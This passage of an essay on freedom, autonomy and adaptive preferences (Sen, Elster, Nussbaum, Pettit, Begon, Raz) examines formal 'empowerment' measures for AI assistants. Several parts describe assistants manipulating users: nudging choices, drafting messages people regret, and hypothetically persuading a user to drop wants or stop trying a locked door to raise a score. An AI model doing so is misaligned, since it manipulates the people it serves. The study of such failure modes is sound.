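where the sum runs over every action a and every later state s′. Only two things determine the result, which are how often she takes each action and where each action leads. If the suggestions range evenly over the 64 evenings, so do her choices, and each choice reliably produces the evening she picked. Her effective empowerment is therefore 6 bits too. Now imagine that she had spent an hour thinking before each choice and had chosen each evening equally often. Both quantities would be the same as before, so the formula would again give 6 bits. Nothing computed from actions and resulting states alone can distinguish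 the two cases, because they differ only in what led to the actions.

Effective empowerment does fall if the assistant books something without waiting for her tap, because her evenings no longer depend on what she does. It also falls to zero if the assistant suggests the same evening every time and she always accepts. But someone who thought hard each day and always reached the same decision would also score zero.

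To fix this, the designers could record the suggestions and measure how much information they carry about her choices. The result would be 6 bits for the woman who always taps "yes" and zero for a woman who chooses without looking at the suggestions. But it would also be 6 bits for a woman who studied every suggestion and agreed for her own reasons. The measure would track agreement, and people who govern themselves can agree with good advice. The designers could instead treat the woman's thoughts as part of the state of the world, but that would measure how many states of mind she could bring about.

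Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, describes a general form of the problem. A nudge changes what people do by changing how choices appear, without changing which choices are available. If an employer enrols all employees in an optional pension plan and lets them opt out, more of them will end up in the plan. Every option remains, so the nudge doesn't change their empowerment. Koralus fears that AI systems nudging people at every turn would amount to "autocomplete for life", in which people's priorities come less and less from themselves. He doesn't recommend going without such systems, because people would then become ineffective as their choices grew more complicated. He would build assistants that help people inquire by asking questions, as Socrates did. Some of the evidence he cites makes the danger look smaller. He notes that strong framing effects are hard to find,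 that at least one of them fades with experience, and that some researchers think no evidence for nudging survives correction for publication bias. However, the woman with the assistant could stop choosing even if nothing nudged her.

Krook argues that people would lose autonomy even to an AI that always acted in their interests. Once it reliably made better decisions than they did, deciding for themselves would only make their lives worse, so they would stop and eventually lose the skill. He compares the result to a conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for an adult whom a court considers unable to make them. He also argues that no benefit could compensate for the loss, and compares people who accept such a bargain to the "happy slaves" of whom American slaveholders boasted. That comparison assumes much of what he needs to show, because people who delegate decisions, unlike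 slaves, can often take them back, at least until they lose the skill or institutions stop accepting human decisions, as Krook expects them to. On Christman's conditions, a person who understood how the habit of delegating had developed, and didn't mind, could be delegating autonomously.

### What people ask assistants to decide

Whether people hand over their judgment is an empirical question. *Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic, ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto, covers 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The researchers call people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. They stress that they are defining outcomes, not capacities, which puts the definition on the exercise side of Taylor's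 distinction. For example, a person who asks an AI to draft a public comment about a forest, and submits a draft that misstates their view, counts as disempowered. Empowerment would miss this, because the person could still have written their own comment and has lost no option. But the definition misses a lack of options, so a prisoner who understands his situation and acts on his own values within it does not count as disempowered.

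One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations and another rated the rest on scales from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. Because a person's values are seldom clear from a transcript, the ratings mostly concern the potential for disempowerment. Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for people to hand over value judgments or actions was rarer, though each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

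In some of these conversations, people repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic interest and received complete messages, with emojis and instructions such as "wait three or four hours before sending". Users usually asked for this kind of help and rarely pushed back. The researchers looked for signs of actual harm, such as regret, and found them for people's actions in 0.018% of conversations, or about one in 5,600. Typically, these people had sent a message that Claude drafted and then said things like "it wasn't me".

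Such regret is evidence that some people felt their actions had not been their own, but it is an uncertain sign of lost self-government. People regret messages that go badly, and someone who got a date with a message the assistant wrote might never mention that it wasn't theirs. Most of those who had acted on distorted beliefs went on believing them and expressed no regret. The researchers therefore treat their figures as a probable lower bound. They also found that moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations on which users had submitted feedback, though the kinds of people giving feedback may have changed. Because the study had no comparison group and rated each conversation separately, it can't show whether using an assistant makes people deliberate less over time. It also can't reliably distinguish people who have stopped thinking from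 people who thought about it and decided to ask.

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested the assistants instead of their users. They had a language model write 500 messages to test each of six behaviours that they considered supportive of human agency. They sent the 3,000 messages to 25 models, the newest of which were GPT-5, Grok-4 and Claude 4.1 Opus, all since superseded. Another model scored each reply by deducting points from ten.

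| Behaviour | What earned a high score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask Clarifying Questions | asking for crucial information that the user left out | 24.2% |
| Maintain Social Boundaries | declining to become the user's partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |
| Encourage Learning | guiding a student who asked not to be told the answer | 33.5% |
| Defer Important Decisions | leaving a major life decision to a user who asked the model to make it | 39.2% |
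| Correct Misinformation | pointing out one false statement in a dense paragraph | 39.6% |
| Avoid Value Manipulation | respecting an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, even at a cost in money | 42.1% |

When users asked for a decision about their lives and promised to act on it, the typical model hesitated and then recommended something anyway. Scores on this test ranged from 2.1% for GPT-4.1-Mini to an average of 59.5% for Anthropic's models, with xAI's models averaging 17.8%. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at respecting unusual values.

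The palindrome test would suit Christman, because a high score doesn't depend on whether the value is sensible. But the tests about relationships and major decisions reward a model for refusing what the user has asked for, on the ground that refusal serves the user's agency better. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that people can reasonably disagree about this, and their data suggest that they do. They had 468 people assess 900 of the replies. Agreement between individual assessors and the average of the others was only 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement between the scoring model and the human average was 0.58.

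The scores come from single replies to invented users, so they measure how assistants behave, not how the replies affect anyone's judgment. A real person whose assistant left the decision to them might think it through or might ask another assistant. Sturgeon and colleagues call for randomized trials, for example in education, to find out how such replies affect people.

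## From 1979: Sen's capability approach

Amartya Sen first outlined the capability approach in a lecture at Stanford University, *Equality of What?* (Sen, 1979), which asked what egalitarians should want people to have equal amounts of. The leading answers were utility, meaning happiness or the satisfaction of desires, and goods such as income. Sen thought that both could overlook a disabled person's needs. Inabilities are central to the capability approach. For example, a woman may be unable to get onto a bus even though she makes all her own decisions.

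Utilitarians want to maximize total utility. Sen imagined a disabled person who gets half as much utility from any given income as a "pleasure-wizard" does. If utility rises with the square root of income, the division of £100 that maximizes the total is £80 for the pleasure-wizard and £20 for the disabled person, who then has less income as well as getting less utility from any given amount. John Rawls measured advantage by primary goods, things that every rational person presumably wants, such as rights, opportunities, income and the social bases of self-respect. By that measure the disabled person should get the same as anyone else, because a disability is not a shortage of goods. Equalizing everyone's total utility would help a disabled person who was unhappy, but not one who was cheerful by temperament or expected little.

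Sen thought that even the cheerful person had a claim to be able to move around. He based this claim on "basic capabilities", such as the ability to move about, meet one's nutritional needs and take part in community life. Rawls had warned that hard cases can "distract our moral perception" by arousing pity, but Sen answered that the problem goes far beyond hard cases. People need more food if they have large bodies, are pregnant or live in cold places. Adam Smith had observed that the clothes a person needs to appear in public without shame depend on the society. Economists now use the term "conversion factors" for the features of people and their surroundings that determine how much they can get out of the same goods.

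### Two neighbours and a bus

A functioning is something a person does or is, such as being nourished or taking part in public life. A person's capability set is all the combinations of functionings the person could achieve.

Suppose two neighbours each have £60 a week for food and transport. Eating well costs £40 a week and eating badly costs £20. Their friends meet at a hall across town that opens five evenings a week. One neighbour takes the bus, which costs £4 return. The other uses a wheelchair and can't board the bus because it has steps, so she needs an adapted taxi, which costs £20 return.

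Each possible week can be written as a vector of two numbers. The first is 1 for eating well and 0 for eating badly, and the second is the number of evenings out. The neighbour who walks can achieve (1, 5), eating well and going out every evening. He can also eat badly or go out less, so his capability set contains twelve vectors. Hers contains five: (0, 0), (0, 1), (0, 2), (1, 0) and (1, 1). She therefore has to eat badly to see her friends twice in a week.

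Sen's formal version, from his 1985 book *Commodities and Capabilities*, is

Q(X) = { b : b = f(c(x)) for some f in F and some x in X }

Here x is a bundle of goods, and c converts goods into their useful characteristics, such as the transport a bicycle provides. A way of using those characteristics, f, yields a vector of functionings, b. X is the set of bundles the person could obtain, F is the set of ways the person could use the characteristics, and Q is the capability set.

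Both neighbours have the same X, because £60 buys either of them the same food, bus tickets and taxi rides, but they differ in F. The wheelchair user can buy a bus ticket, but nothing in her F turns it into an evening out. Her disadvantage depends on the buses as well as on her body. If the bus company fitted ramps, her capability set would become the same as her neighbour's with no change in her income. Without ramps, she would need another £80 a week to eat well and go out every evening.

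Of the two neighbours, he clearly has the better capability set, because he can achieve everything she can and more. If each could do something the other couldn't, someone would have to judge how much the different functionings mattered. Sen accepted that such judgments were unavoidable. In his 1979 lecture he had also said that the weights would depend on a society's culture, and that equality of basic capabilities was only a partial guide to what is good.

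### Fasting and starving

In standard consumer theory, an option set is worth exactly as much as its best option. If the neighbour who walks would choose (1, 5) anyway, he loses nothing when the other eleven options disappear. Sen thought this was wrong if freedom has value in itself.

A person who is fasting may eat as little as a person who is starving, so their functionings are the same if we consider only how much they eat. But fasting means going without food when one could eat. If the food disappears, the person who was fasting can no longer fast, and has lost something even though they would not have eaten the food.

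Sen offered two ways to represent this loss. One is to treat choosing as a valuable functioning in its own right. The other is to include the alternatives in the description of what the person chooses, so that x/S means choosing x from the set S. If S shrinks to a smaller set T, a person who still chooses x now has x/T, which may be worth less. Under this "refined" description, a set is worth as much as its best member, because the member's value already includes the value of having a choice. Sen's claim that a set can be worth more than its best member therefore applies only when we describe the members without their alternatives. He thought the difference between the two representations was mostly a matter of form.

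The point also undermines a common test of rationality, which requires someone who picks x from a set to still pick x after some of the other options disappear. Sen said that he might choose to read *The Times* when he could read any newspaper, but read no newspaper if the government banned all the others, which would fail the test without being irrational.

Empowerment is lower for someone who is starving than for someone who is fasting, because the starving person has no food to refuse. Effective empowerment doesn't reflect this difference, because an option that someone never takes adds nothing to it.

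### Freedom without levers

Some of what people want to achieve has little to do with their own well-being. Sen called the freedom to achieve well-being "well-being freedom" and the freedom to advance whatever goals a person has reason to pursue "agency freedom". Someone who goes on hunger strike to get a prisoner released is using agency freedom at the expense of their well-being. The wheelchair user would also be using it if she campaigned for ramps in a town she was about to leave. Begon (2015) notes in *Athletic Policy, Passive Well-Being* that capabilities are well-being freedoms, though Sen would want governments to promote both kinds of freedom.

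Sen also distinguished control from effective freedom. People have control over a result if their own choices bring it about. They have effective freedom if the result is what they would have chosen, even if someone else brings it about. When a government eradicates malaria, the residents don't control the result, but Sen would still say that they are freer, because they can now live without malaria, as they would choose to. In *Capability and Freedom*, Pettit (2001) recounts another of Sen's examples, in which doctors withhold a treatment from an unconscious patient because the patient would have refused it. The doctors think that withholding it makes recovery less likely, but Sen thought that doing so respected the patient's liberty.

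If effective freedom counts, public health is one of the main ways to make people freer. Sen pointed out that in 1984 South Africa's income per head was $2,340 and its life expectancy 54, while Sri Lanka's were $360 and 70. Sri Lanka's government had introduced free or subsidized food in 1942 and expanded its medical services, partly to fight malaria. Annual deaths fell from 20.6 per thousand people in 1940 to 12.6 in 1950. In England and Wales, life expectancy rose by six or seven years in each decade that included a world war, but by only one to about four years in the other decades up to 1960. Sen credited the wartime distribution of food and health care.

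Life expectancy measures what people achieve, not how free they are, but Sen thought it a fair guide to freedom because people nearly always take the chance to live longer. The timing of these improvements fits his explanation, but it doesn't separate the effect of food from that of medicine or malaria control. The economists Surjit Bhalla and Paul Glewwe argued that Sri Lanka's progress after 1960 was unexceptional. Sen replied that they had started too late, because the death rate had already fallen to 8.6 by 1960.

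### The malaria switch

Empowerment, unlike Sen's effective freedom, reflects only outcomes that the person's own actions affect. Eradicating malaria can still raise empowerment, because healthy people can carry out their plans more reliably. Suppose a woman can choose among eight places to go, but malaria keeps her in bed one day in ten, whatever she chooses. Her choice then determines where she goes only nine times in ten, and her empowerment is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 bits. Without malaria, it would be 3 bits.

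Suppose an assistant gives her a switch that turns malaria in her valley on and off. If she can tell which setting the switch is on, her empowerment is log₂(2³ + 2^2.7), or about 3.86 bits. So by this measure the switch is better for her than eradication, although she would never turn malaria on. The figures depend on the example, but an extra option can never lower empowerment, because the calculation can always assume that the person never uses it. Olsaretti (2005), a philosopher who defends Sen, thinks it implausible that people should have control over whether there is malaria around them, instead of being rid of it. Sen's effective freedom avoids this result because it depends on whether people can live as they would choose to.

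Empowerment accounts for conversion factors better, because the wheelchair user's body and the steps on the bus both reduce it. If she can reliably achieve any of her five vectors, her empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, while her neighbour with twelve has about 3.58 bits. A measure based on income alone would miss this gap. But the calculation needs an accurate model of the person, because an assistant that assumed an average body would give both neighbours the same score.

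The sharpest difference is over which outcomes count. Suppose the assistant does nothing about the bus and instead gives the wheelchair user a lamp with three colour settings. Combining her five possible weeks with the three colours gives fifteen outcomes, or about 3.91 bits, which is more than her neighbour has. She still can't eat well and see her friends twice in the same week. Sen would give the lamp little or no weight, because he counted only functionings that people have reason to value. Agency freedom is wider than capability and might include some strange projects, but only ones that someone has reason to pursue.

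### Cohen's athlete

Cohen, who had argued that lacking money means lacking freedom, agreed with Sen that equality should concern something between goods and utility. He called it "midfare", meaning what goods do for people, apart from the utility that results. Goods give people capabilities, but they also benefit people who exercise none. Begon reports that Cohen's examples included babies, who get nourishment from food they do nothing to obtain. Adults can likewise get nourishment from a drip, or be healthy because they live where there is no malaria.

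Cohen accused Sen of leaving out these passive benefits and so holding an "athletic" idea of a good life, in which people do well only through their own activity. Olsaretti summarizes the charge as a dilemma. If Sen counts freedom from malaria as a capability, he is using "freedom" too loosely, and if he doesn't, he is overlooking something that plainly makes people's lives better.

Sen answered in 1993 that "athleticism was never intended", and that other people's choices and public policy can greatly enhance a person's freedom. Pettit tried to explain how this could be true without counting every lucky outcome as freedom. He distinguished decisive choice, where a person's choosing settles what happens, from decisive preference, where what the person would choose settles it, even if somebody else acts. In Sen's example of police who prevent street crime, citizens don't control the police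 directly, but the police act as they do because citizens want safe streets, and citizens would make them change if they stopped. People can therefore have this kind of freedom without being athletic. If a swamp happened to dry up, that would satisfy people's preferences, but those preferences wouldn't be decisive.

For Pettit, a preference is decisive only if it is effective whatever its content and without depending on anyone's favour. Without the first condition, a prisoner could become free by coming to like prison. To illustrate the second, he imagined an oil-rich ruler who, on a whim, gives his poor subjects plenty of food, excellent teachers, subsidized helicopters and treatment at the best foreign hospitals. They can decline any of it, and the ruler will probably continue to provide it. Pettit said that these people have good prospects of functioning well but lack the capability to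 do so, because everything depends on one man's goodwill. If they had to flatter him to keep the benefits, their position would be plainly degrading.

The example answers part of Cohen's charge. Cohen thought it doesn't matter how a person came to have something, yet most people would see something wrong with the subjects' position. But Pettit's conditions don't fit the malaria case very well. They require an individual's preference to be effective whatever its content, and a resident who wanted to keep malaria in the valley would not get their way. At most, the residents as a group have a decisive preference. Pettit acknowledged that democratic institutions provide such freedom only modestly and "in a collective form".

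Pettit's second condition also goes beyond what Sen believed. Pettit called the result non-domination, which means not being subject to another person's unchecked power to interfere, even if that person never uses it. Begon reports that Sen thought a disabled woman who can go out whenever she likes because volunteers always help her has the same capability as a woman whose servants must obey her. On Pettit's account, only the second woman has the capability, because the volunteers could stop coming. Pettit therefore defends Sen from Cohen by making Sen's idea of freedom more demanding.

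Begon defends the capability approach in the opposite way, by accepting that freedom requires control and that benefits like malaria eradication are not themselves freedoms. Eradication is valuable as a means to capabilities such as being able to work or study. Passive benefits can also improve people's lives without being capabilities, because an account of what governments should provide need not cover everything that makes a life go well. Begon argues that governments should not impose even eradication on a population without consulting it, just as they should not sterilize someone without consent. Because everyone in a valley shares the same mosquitoes, they should decide together through democratic institutions.

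This separates what is good for people from what a government may do to them, a distinction missing from Cohen's charge. But one resident's vote among a million will almost never change the result, so it gives that person hardly more control over malaria than they would have under a decree. The stronger reason for holding the vote is Begon's point about respect, that officials should not treat people as unfit to decide for themselves.

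### Who decides what there is reason to value

The lamp and the malaria switch seem to show that a good measure of freedom has to be selective. Robert Sugden, a British economist, objects to the way Sen selects. People often want things that others think they have no reason to want. If a person's well-being depends on the freedom to achieve what they have reason to value, someone has to judge those reasons, and that judgment can override the person's own. According to *Sugden's Critique of the Capability Approach*, Sugden worries that society or theorists will decide what is best for people and restrict their liberty accordingly. His evidence includes the work of the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who drew up a list of central capabilities.

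Sugden prefers an idea he finds in John Stuart Mill, that people should be free to act on whatever desires they have, provided that resources were fairly distributed to begin with. He defines an opportunity as anything a person has the power to bring about if they choose to. He argues that more opportunity is in everyone's interest because it lets people satisfy whatever preferences they turn out to have, including ones that are inconsistent or that nobody else understands. On this view, the wheelchair user can spend her money on coloured lamps without having to justify her choice to others.

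This is close to the case for goal-agnostic assistance, but it doesn't support measuring empowerment. Sugden (2010), in *Opportunity as mutual advantage*, argues that any measure based on the contents of a person's opportunity set misses that opportunity is open-ended. Empowerment is such a measure, because a designer must specify in advance which actions and outcomes the calculation includes. Shops, by contrast, can offer a new product that nobody had listed as an option. Sugden therefore suggests discussing fair distribution in terms of real income, meaning what people's money can buy.

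Sen's original objection applies here. The two neighbours have the same £60 and face the same prices, but one can see his friends every evening and the other has to choose between company and decent food. Sugden could support extra income for her. But to decide whether she needs an extra £80 or nothing, someone has to judge that seeing friends and eating well matter, and that something like her inability to climb trees does not call for the same compensation. A government that refused to make such judgments would still have to decide whether to pay for ramps.

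Judging which options matter is also different from making people take them. A bus with ramps lets the wheelchair user go out, but she can stay at home if she prefers. Sen thought that choosing can have value in itself, which gave him a reason to object if officials forced her to attend the hall, even if they were right that she would enjoy it. He also wanted people to decide which capabilities matter through democratic discussion, rather than leave the decision to theorists. In *Reason, Freedom and Well-being*, Sen (2006) acknowledged Mill's influence on him but complained of serious misinterpretation in one of the articles comparing them.

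*Sugden's Critique of the Capability Approach* concludes that the objection succeeds against a narrow reading of Sen's approach, which Sen himself thought left too little room for liberty, but is weaker against a broad one. It also defends Nussbaum, arguing that she follows Mill in letting people act on whatever desires they have if they don't harm others. But even on the broad reading, a majority can leave someone out without forbidding anything. If voters decide that evenings with friends matter and that a solitary hobby doesn't, they may pay for the bus to the hall but not for the equipment a disabled person needs to pursue the hobby at home. That person's freedom would then depend on persuading others that the hobby was worth having.

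## From the early 1980s: wants that shrink to fit circumstances

If freedom is the ability to do what one wants, a contented slave is free. Berlin said that becoming freer by giving up desires is like cutting off a wounded leg to stop the pain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a few defenders of positive liberty accept the conclusion about the slave. Defenders of negative liberty usually avoid it by saying that people are free if nobody prevents them from doing whatever they might want to do, not just what they currently want, so the slave's contentment makes no difference.

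That definition doesn't help anyone who measures well-being by whether people get what they want. Many economists use this measure, and so do AI assistants that learn people's preferences and try to satisfy them.

### The fox and the grapes

Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, took up the problem in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable, a hungry fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are too sour to eat. A utilitarian who counts satisfied wants sees no loss in keeping the grapes from him, because he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he was convinced that he couldn't have them. Elster called such wants adaptive preferences, and asked why they should determine what is just when a lack of options had shaped them. In *The Market and the Forum* (1986), he added the opposite case, in which people want something because they don't have it. There is little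 point in satisfying that want, because it disappears once they get the thing.

Elster didn't object to every want that fits a person's circumstances. People can also practise what he called character planning, by recognizing their limits and deliberately cultivating tastes they can satisfy. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds three ways of separating this from sour grapes in Elster's book and rejects them all:

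- Sour grapes is a blind causal process and character planning is a deliberate strategy. But deliberate strategies have causes too.
- Sour grapes happens without the person's awareness. But so does the formation of most wants, including the wants for food and sleep.
- In character planning, a person's higher-order preferences shape their other wants, while in sour grapes mere drives do. But the philosopher Marilyn Friedman described a wife, brought up to be obedient, who wants not to wash the dishes and also wants to be rid of that disobedient want. If her higher-order preference wins, she hardly seems more autonomous.

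Colburn proposes that a want lacks independence when its explanation can hold only while the person is unaware of it. The fox can't think "I call the grapes sour because I can't reach them" and still believe that he rejects them for their sourness. But someone who takes up chess after a knee injury can know that the injury led them to it and still enjoy chess. The philosopher Luc Bovens, in *Sour grapes and character planning* (1992), instead distinguished the two cases in his title by whether the person's preferences fit together. They do after character planning, whereas the fox rejects the grapes but presumably still likes ripe fruit.

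Elster also had a more practical test, which Nussbaum quotes in *Women and Human Development* (2000). If a person wants to do something and is free either to do it or not to, then necessity can't have shaped the want. He inferred that people's freedom depends on the number and importance of the things that meet this test. The contented slave's wish to obey doesn't count, because the slave isn't free to disobey.

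This test covers only the present. A woman who has been locked indoors for thirty years, and gave up on going out long ago, passes it as soon as someone unlocks the door, because she wants to stay in and is free to stay or go. Elster's measure of freedom has a related gap. By that measure, being able to go out adds nothing to her freedom, because she doesn't want to.

### People who report that they are content

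Sen's best-known example is a health survey carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine. By Nussbaum's account, 45.6% of widowers described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5% of widows. (Begon, in *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015), gives 48.5% for the widowers.) A health service that responded to complaints would therefore have treated the men first, even though the widows were more often malnourished and had more of the related health problems.

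People may not tell a surveyor how they feel. Some of the widows may have felt ill but thought it improper to complain. Nussbaum cites evidence of everyday resistance by women in South Asia, some of whom may have been less resigned than they appeared. Even if the widows were only being discreet, their answers were a bad guide to who needed a doctor.

Nussbaum adds cases from her own conversations in India. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion. She didn't protest, because she thought this was how things were and always would be. Vasanti stayed for years with a husband who beat her, thinking that abuse was bad but part of a woman's lot. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum met severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they apparently felt no anger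 about this and didn't consider themselves malnourished.

Only some of this resembles the fable. The fox wanted the grapes first, but the village women had known no other way of living, and Vasanti never stopped disliking the beatings. In *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Robeyns points out that Elster described just one kind of adaptation, an unconscious escape from the discomfort of wanting what one can't have. Colburn's test has the same limit, because Jayamma might be able to explain accurately why she never hoped for better wages, and the reasons for her resignation need not be hidden from her.

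After the programme, the village women protested to the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. If welfare is measured by satisfied wants, the programme may at first have made them worse off, since they now wanted things they hadn't missed. Nussbaum counts it as progress when people come to see that they have a right to better treatment, even before they get it. She also reports that the women were happy with the changes and wouldn't choose to go back. That is some evidence that the programme didn't merely impose foreign tastes on them, though successfully indoctrinated people wouldn't want to go back either.

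### Serving a reduced want, or producing one

An assistant that learned these women's preferences perfectly could still have served them badly, because injustice had reduced what they wanted. It would have had little reason to find a doctor for the widows or to challenge Jayamma's wages. Nussbaum calls the view that all existing preferences count equally "subjective welfarism", and she objects that it leaves no room for radical criticism of unjust institutions.

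An assistant scored on the share of a user's wants that it satisfies might also raise its score by changing those wants. If the user has ten wants and the assistant can satisfy six, it scores 60%. With a lot of work it might manage a seventh. But it would score 100% if it used the method Berlin compared to amputation and persuaded the user that the other four were never worth having.

The original assistance game rules this out by assuming that the human's preferences stay fixed. Real preferences change, so a designer has to decide which ones count. An assistant that serves the wants a person had at the start will keep serving them even after the person has changed their mind for good reasons. But if it serves whatever the person ends up wanting, it has an incentive to make those wants easier to satisfy.

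Colburn's account helps explain what would be wrong with the second assistant. He borrows an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single frames advertising ice cream during a film. Viewers come to want ice cream and think they want it for its taste. An assistant that steered its user toward easily satisfied wants would undermine the user's autonomy in the same way if its methods worked only while the user didn't notice them. Open advice is different, because the user can know that the advice changed their mind and still agree with it.

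Maximizing empowerment seems to avoid both problems, because the formula doesn't include what the person wants. An assistant therefore gains nothing by lowering someone's hopes, but the formula also gives it no reason to leave people's wants alone.

### One locked door and two formulas

An invented example shows how much the designer's choice of formula matters. A woman's house has a kitchen, bedroom, bathroom and hall, and the street door leads to four places outside. When the door is unlocked, she can always reach any of the eight. When it is locked, every attempt to go out leaves her in the hall. She divides her indoor trips evenly among the four rooms and her attempted outdoor trips evenly among the four places outside. Only how often she tries to go out varies.

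| Share of trips she tries to make outdoors | Empowerment: locked, unlocked | Effective empowerment: locked, unlocked | Gain in effective empowerment from unlocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| half | 2 bits, 3 bits | 1.55 bits, 3 bits | 1.45 bits |
| one in ten | 2 bits, 3 bits | 1.98 bits, 2.47 bits | 0.49 bits |
| none | 2 bits, 3 bits | 2 bits, 2 bits | 0 bits |

Unlocking the door always adds one bit of empowerment. It adds 1.45 bits of effective empowerment if she still tries to get out half the time, but nothing once she has given up. An assistant that maximizes effective empowerment therefore has less reason to unlock the door the more she has adapted to being locked in.

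Giving up on the locked door even raises her effective empowerment, from 1.55 bits to 2. When half her trips fail, she ends up in the hall five times out of eight, so an observer can often guess where she will be. Once she keeps to the four rooms, each of her actions again makes a difference to where she ends up. An assistant could therefore gain 0.45 bits by talking her out of trying the door, without unlocking it. It could also gain by persuading someone with settled habits to visit every room equally often. So a designer who switches from empowerment to effective empowerment can bring back the incentive to change people instead of their circumstances.

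*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* presents the dependence on behaviour as an advantage, because it directs help toward the states a person wants to reach instead of all states. That aim is sensible when the person's wants are sound, but if a lack of options has shaped those wants, the help goes to options the person already has. The paper's proof about reward also assumes that goals are evenly spread, and adaptation breaks this assumption by removing goals that people can't reach.

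Two features of the method reduce the problem. First, the proof assumes that people choose better actions more often but never rule out worse ones, so if a woman still tries the door one time in ten, unlocking it raises the assistant's score by about half a bit. Second, the assistant learns by trial and error, so it might unlock the door by accident and find that its score rises when she starts going out. This works only if she discovers that the door is open, though, and someone who has given up may never check. The assistant that Du and colleagues built avoids the problem by estimating a person's options from simulated random actions rather than from the person's habits.

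### Options that people don't know they have

Empowerment has the opposite weakness. If the woman wrongly believes the door is locked, the formula still counts all eight destinations as available to her.

The Self-Employed Women's Association, an Indian organization of poor working women, made videos for women like its members. Nussbaum quotes Lila Datania, a vegetable vendor who worked on the videos, as saying that viewers gained confidence from seeing women like themselves do something brave and new. A poor woman who saw another working in health care could think that she might learn to do it too. The videos did not change any laws or open any clinics, so if the viewers could already have trained as health workers, their empowerment did not change. Their effective empowerment could have risen once they started to act, so it is the better measure in this case.

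A designer could count only the actions a person believes are possible. Telling the woman about the unlocked door would then add the missing bit, and unlocking it in secret would add nothing, which seems right. But some people know they could leave and find it unthinkable, and it isn't obvious whether the designer should count leaving as one of their possible actions. If the designer counts it, the measure leaves out how they feel. If the designer excludes it, the assistant will treat their upbringing as a fixed limit and may look for improvements elsewhere.

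### When adapting is reasonable

Ignoring people's wants also means ignoring the cases where they were right to change them. Nussbaum points out that children who want to fly like birds get over it, and that she herself once wanted to be the best opera singer in the world. These changes look like the fox's, since people find they can't have something and stop wanting it, often without consciously planning to, but they are usually better off. She concludes that Elster's account of how a want forms can't explain why giving up on clean water is worse than giving up on flying, and that he would need a theory of justice that identifies the goods people are entitled to. Empowerment can't explain the difference either, since a bit gained by flying counts as much as a bit gained by having clean water.

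People also narrow their options on purpose. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a family that has a child and can then travel to fewer places on holiday. Few people would want an assistant that discourages having children for that reason. Asking whether a person would endorse an adaptation on reflection may not be enough to tell an assistant which adaptations to respect. The parents and the former aspiring opera singer would endorse theirs, but the obedient wife in Friedman's example might too.

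The sharpest dispute concerns disability. In *Disability and adaptive preference*, Barnes (2009) objected to Nussbaum's approach. As Begon presents the argument, Nussbaum counts bodily health and the use of the senses among the things everyone should be able to have, so she must treat disabled people who are satisfied with their lives as merely having adapted to a loss. Barnes would instead distrust wants that arise from injustice, such as a kidnap victim's loyalty to the kidnapper, and trust those that arise from facts about who a person is, which for her include disability, sex and sexuality. In *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?*, Marsh (2019) quotes Barnes's remark that most people in the 1950s thought it common sense that being gay was less good than being straight.

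Begon agrees with part of this. She argues that deafness and blindness needn't deprive anyone of a central capability, and that most of the harm comes from societies designed for other people. She notes that deaf people who make demands in the name of justice tend to ask for respect for sign language rather than compensation for missing music. But chronic pain and severe paralysis take away central capabilities however society is arranged, so Begon doesn't think Barnes's distinction works for every disability.

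Empowerment counts only the outcomes a person can tell apart, so deafness lowers it whenever sounds carry information that nothing else does. A deaf woman may have thought hard about her life and concluded that she lacks nothing important, but her conclusion doesn't affect the calculation, and neither does the resignation of the woman behind the locked door. She can refuse a hearing implant, but an assistant with one free afternoon might still spend it arranging an implant she doesn't want instead of interpreting for her at a meeting she wants to attend.

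### Respecting people whose wants have adapted

Begon reports that the philosopher Serene Khader warns against treating the Bengali widows as irrational. If their circumstances weren't going to change, accepting hunger might have been sensible. A mother who feeds her children first may care more about them than about herself, or may expect them to look after her later.

Begon responds that "adaptive" can mean two things. A preference may be a poor guide to what is good for the person who has it, or to what that person is entitled to. A kidnap victim who no longer wants to be released has a preference that is adaptive in both senses. The fox's preference is adaptive only in the first sense, because he isn't entitled to the grapes. A widow's acceptance of hunger may be adaptive only in the second sense. It may be her best response to a bad situation, but it is still no reason to give her less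 medical care than a widower.

Begon identifies preferences that are unreliable about entitlements by asking whether the person had the central capabilities when the preference formed. Nussbaum's version seems to require people to value those capabilities before their views count, which makes the list of capabilities hard to challenge. Begon requires only that they have had the opportunity they reject. A woman who once had the chance to earn her own living and decided against it therefore gets a say in whether that chance belongs on the list. This test is less insulting than calling people irrational, but it still discounts the views of people who never had the chance, and it depends on a prior judgment about which opportunities are central.

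An assistant that maximizes empowerment avoids one source of disrespect because it doesn't have to diagnose anyone's preferences. But it can still override them in practice. On Begon's view, a mother's willingness to go hungry is no reason for a clinic to treat her last, though it may be a good guide to what she has most reason to do with her own food. An assistant that maximized her empowerment over the coming year would have a reason to keep her from giving her meal to her children, because malnutrition would leave her able to do less.

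## From 1986: autonomy as an adequate range of valuable options

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz, a legal and political philosopher at Oxford, based his account of freedom on having enough options. Parents who can travel to fewer places after having a child, for example, may still have all the choice they need to run their own lives. Raz thought freedom mattered because it serves autonomy, and he described an autonomous person as "part author of his own life".

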